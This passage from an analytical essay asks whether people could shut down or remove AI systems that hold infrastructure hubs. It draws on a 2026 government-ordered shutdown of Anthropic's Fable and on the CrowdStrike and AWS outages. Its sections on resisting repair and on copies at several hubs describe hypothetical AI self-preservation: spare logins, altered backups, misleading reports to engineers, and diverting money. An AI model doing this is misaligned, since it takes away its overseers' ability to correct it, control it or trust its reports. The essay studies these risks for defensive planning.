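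The shutdown therefore took less than five hours once there was a legal order, after most of a day of failed persuasion. It is the best evidence so far that a developer can disable a frontier model worldwide within hours. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also offered the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, where it later had to restore access separately. An agent built on Fable would have lost its model wherever it was working, including inside a bank.

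Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an off switch is enough only if people recognize the danger in time, the dangerous activity is confined to parts they can reach, and stopping it does not create a greater hazard. All three conditions were met in June. Officials knew which models they wanted to stop and who ran them. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and there is no report that either model did anything to stay online.

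The order also affected only copies that Anthropic or its partners served. If someone had stolen the weights and run them on other machines, Anthropic could not have shut those copies down. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could restore the service on July 1.

Stopping the models also caused fairly little disruption for their users, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. It would have disrupted a bank that had relied on Fable for sanctions screening for three years much more, especially if the bank had dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

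### What two accidents required people to repair by hand

Nobody has had to take a hub back from an AI system, but large accidental failures show how quickly people can restore systems that others depend on. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The software was designed to take 20 pieces of data but received 21, which crashed the computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

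CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Most of the repair work remained, because computers that had crashed often could not download the correction and someone had to go to each one and fix it. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and experts to help customers. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company introduced automated repair techniques on July 22, and more than 97 percent of the affected type of software was online again by July 24. The figure reached about 99 percent on July 29, which is within the normal week-to-week variation.

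In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to look for failures at 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759. Of the hospitals whose network recovery they could time, 58 percent recovered within six hours and 8 percent took more than 48. The scans could not show whether staff had found another way to work in the meantime, or whether CrowdStrike's update caused every failure.

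The other accident began on the night of October 19, 2025, when software at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, deleted the list of internet addresses that other computers needed to reach DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in northern Virginia. Several copies of a program kept this list up to date. One copy was running late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. That left no addresses, and the software could not repair the mistake.

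AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. But the failure had already spread to the system that manages AWS's physical servers. When DynamoDB came back, that system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that it got stuck. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, most of it after the original fault was fixed. Malinga (2025), in *Biggest outages of 2025*, reports that users sent more than 17 million reports to the website Downdetector.

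Some of the tools AWS's engineers needed for the repair depended on the service that had failed, so they had to restore those tools before they could continue. The outage also kept customers from opening support requests for almost three hours. People trying to take back a hub could have the same trouble if their passwords, messages or instructions were stored on it.

Servers that were already running kept working throughout the outage. An AI system on one of them could probably have kept running, although it might have lost its connections to other services. Breaking a cloud provider's management software is therefore an unreliable way to stop an AI system, and it causes serious trouble for everyone else.

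AWS's response to the outage is also somewhat encouraging. Engineers relieved the problem by switching off an automatic process that was wrongly removing healthy equipment from service. Afterwards, AWS disabled worldwide the software that had caused the failure, until engineers could correct it. So AWS could remove an important piece of automation and keep the hub running. But that software followed fixed rules, and AWS's engineers understood it. Replacing an AI system that had made thousands of judgments a day could take much longer.

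### When something resists the repair

Unlike a technical fault, an AI system trying to keep a hub could work against the engineers' repairs by creating spare logins, altering backups or sending them misleading reports. The owners would also have to decide which records they could still trust. AWS could tell that its fault was fixed once it had restored the correct addresses and the service worked, but a hub might appear to work perfectly while an intruder still had access.

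*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that a hospital forced onto emergency procedures by a successful attack stays on them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million. Most hospitals in the CrowdStrike study recovered within hours. The two recovery times are not directly comparable, because the CrowdStrike study also counted minor disruptions. They still suggest that repairs take much longer when the owners have to remove an intruder and check what it changed.

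Repairs could also start late if an intruder went unnoticed. The CrowdStrike and AWS failures were obvious within minutes, and after the first, Microsoft worked with its rivals Google and AWS on the most effective ways to repair customers' machines. An AI system that used a hub only to watch its traffic would cause no such visible failure. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by the AI models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But two of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered during tests had not noticed, so even easily detectable attacks may be missed if nobody is looking for them.

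Copies at several hubs are easier to discover than a single copy but harder to remove completely, and a copy that survived could let the others back in. If each hub holds one copy and a search has an independent 90 percent chance of removing each, it has a 59 percent chance of removing every copy from five hubs and a 12 percent chance from twenty.

An AI system that used a hub to get information, money or protection would need the hub to keep working, so it might do less damage than an accident such as a faulty update, which can stop a hub completely. The danger would rise when the owners tried to remove the system, because it would then have less to lose by damaging the hub.

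### A few switches or a few targets?

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether concentration would help people or the AI system. One side argues that people can guard a few places better than many. Research cited by Akimitsu describes computing power as unusually easy to govern because it can be detected and measured, its owners can exclude others from it, and its supply chain is so concentrated. A data centre with 100,000 H200 chips would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, including cooling, so it would be hard to hide. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI systems are confined to data centres.

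People might fail to cut off an AI system in time because access to a few hubs would let it do an enormous amount at once. CrowdStrike accidentally disabled millions of computers in 78 minutes because it could update all of them. An AI system that controlled such an update service could do the same deliberately, or use the service to give itself access to customers' computers. Repairs would take days, so the attacker would have a large advantage in speed.

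These claims are about different switches. In June 2026, concentration helped the government because one company controlled access to Fable and obeyed the order. In July 2024, concentration made one company's mistake much worse. If people and an AI system competed for control of the same switch, the result would depend on which side could operate it while the other tried to stop them. A cloud provider is better protected if its staff can disconnect a customer's servers by hand than if they need approval from the AI system they are trying to remove.

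Even if people can shut off the AI system, they may depend on it so much that doing so would harm them more than leaving it in place. The hub's owners are then the target in the participation constraint, and their outside option is to run the hub without the AI system. That option may be very poor if nobody remembers how to do it.

Suppose a payment hub's users lose $1 billion for every day it is closed, and restoring it without the AI system would take ten days. Removing the system would then cost $10 billion. If the system is diverting $20 million a day, the diverted money would take 500 days to reach that amount, so the owners might reasonably hesitate. But if they had practised running the hub without the system and could restore it in half a day, removal would cost $500 million, which the diverted money would reach in 25 days.

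The calculation leaves out the possibility that the AI system will later do something much worse, which is a reason to act sooner. It also assumes that the owners bear their users' losses. But the diverted money came out of other people's accounts, while the owners might have to explain the closure to angry customers immediately. That would make them slower to act than the calculation implies.

The cases partly support the worry about dependence. In June, the government already had a reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. It lifted the controls after 18 days, even though the models were new and their users had alternatives. AWS's long recovery shows how disruptive an unprepared shutdown can be. But most hospitals recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within hours, and AWS switched off faulty automation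 during a crisis. People who depend on a hub can therefore sometimes manage without one part of it.

Preparation costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong. A bank that kept enough people to screen all its payments by hand would lose most of the savings from using AI. It would be cheaper to keep a simpler program ready and enough trained staff for the most urgent payments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also suggests circuit breakers for systems such as stock markets and power grids, where one failure can set off others.

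### Copies run from downloaded weights

Both sides' arguments about central switches are weaker for open-weight models, because an order like the one in June cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The ten H200 chips needed to run a copy of Kimi K3 would draw 15 to 20 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen American homes, which no utility would find suspicious.

Governments also do not know where all the chips are. By SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling, enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to run at least 75,000 copies of Kimi K3, if every chip is as capable as an H200. Most are presumably doing ordinary work for Chinese companies, but their presence there shows how incomplete the existing controls are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track chips from sale to disposal and that manufacturers add features that report a chip's location. Such features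 would do little to help track older chips that cannot be updated.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that finding the hardware a rogue AI system runs on could be very difficult or effectively impossible. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a RAND report examined three drastic alternatives and found none of them reliable: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and the use of other AI systems against the rogue one. A pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet has no single centre where someone could switch it off.

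Even if nobody can find a copy in a warehouse, it needs access to the hub's computers to hold the hub, and the hub's owners can cut off that access without knowing where the copy is. They can cancel its logins, disconnect the affected machines from the internet and rebuild them from clean backups. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organization can practise this kind of containment on its own systems, even in a country with no frontier AI developer. The surviving copy could try to break in again, so the owners would also have to find the weakness that first let it in.

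Downloaded weights could also help the owners. If they could no longer trust the AI system that screened their payments, they could replace it with an open-weight model on their own machines. They would have to test the replacement beforehand, because it might have the same weaknesses, especially if it came from the same family of models as the system they had removed.
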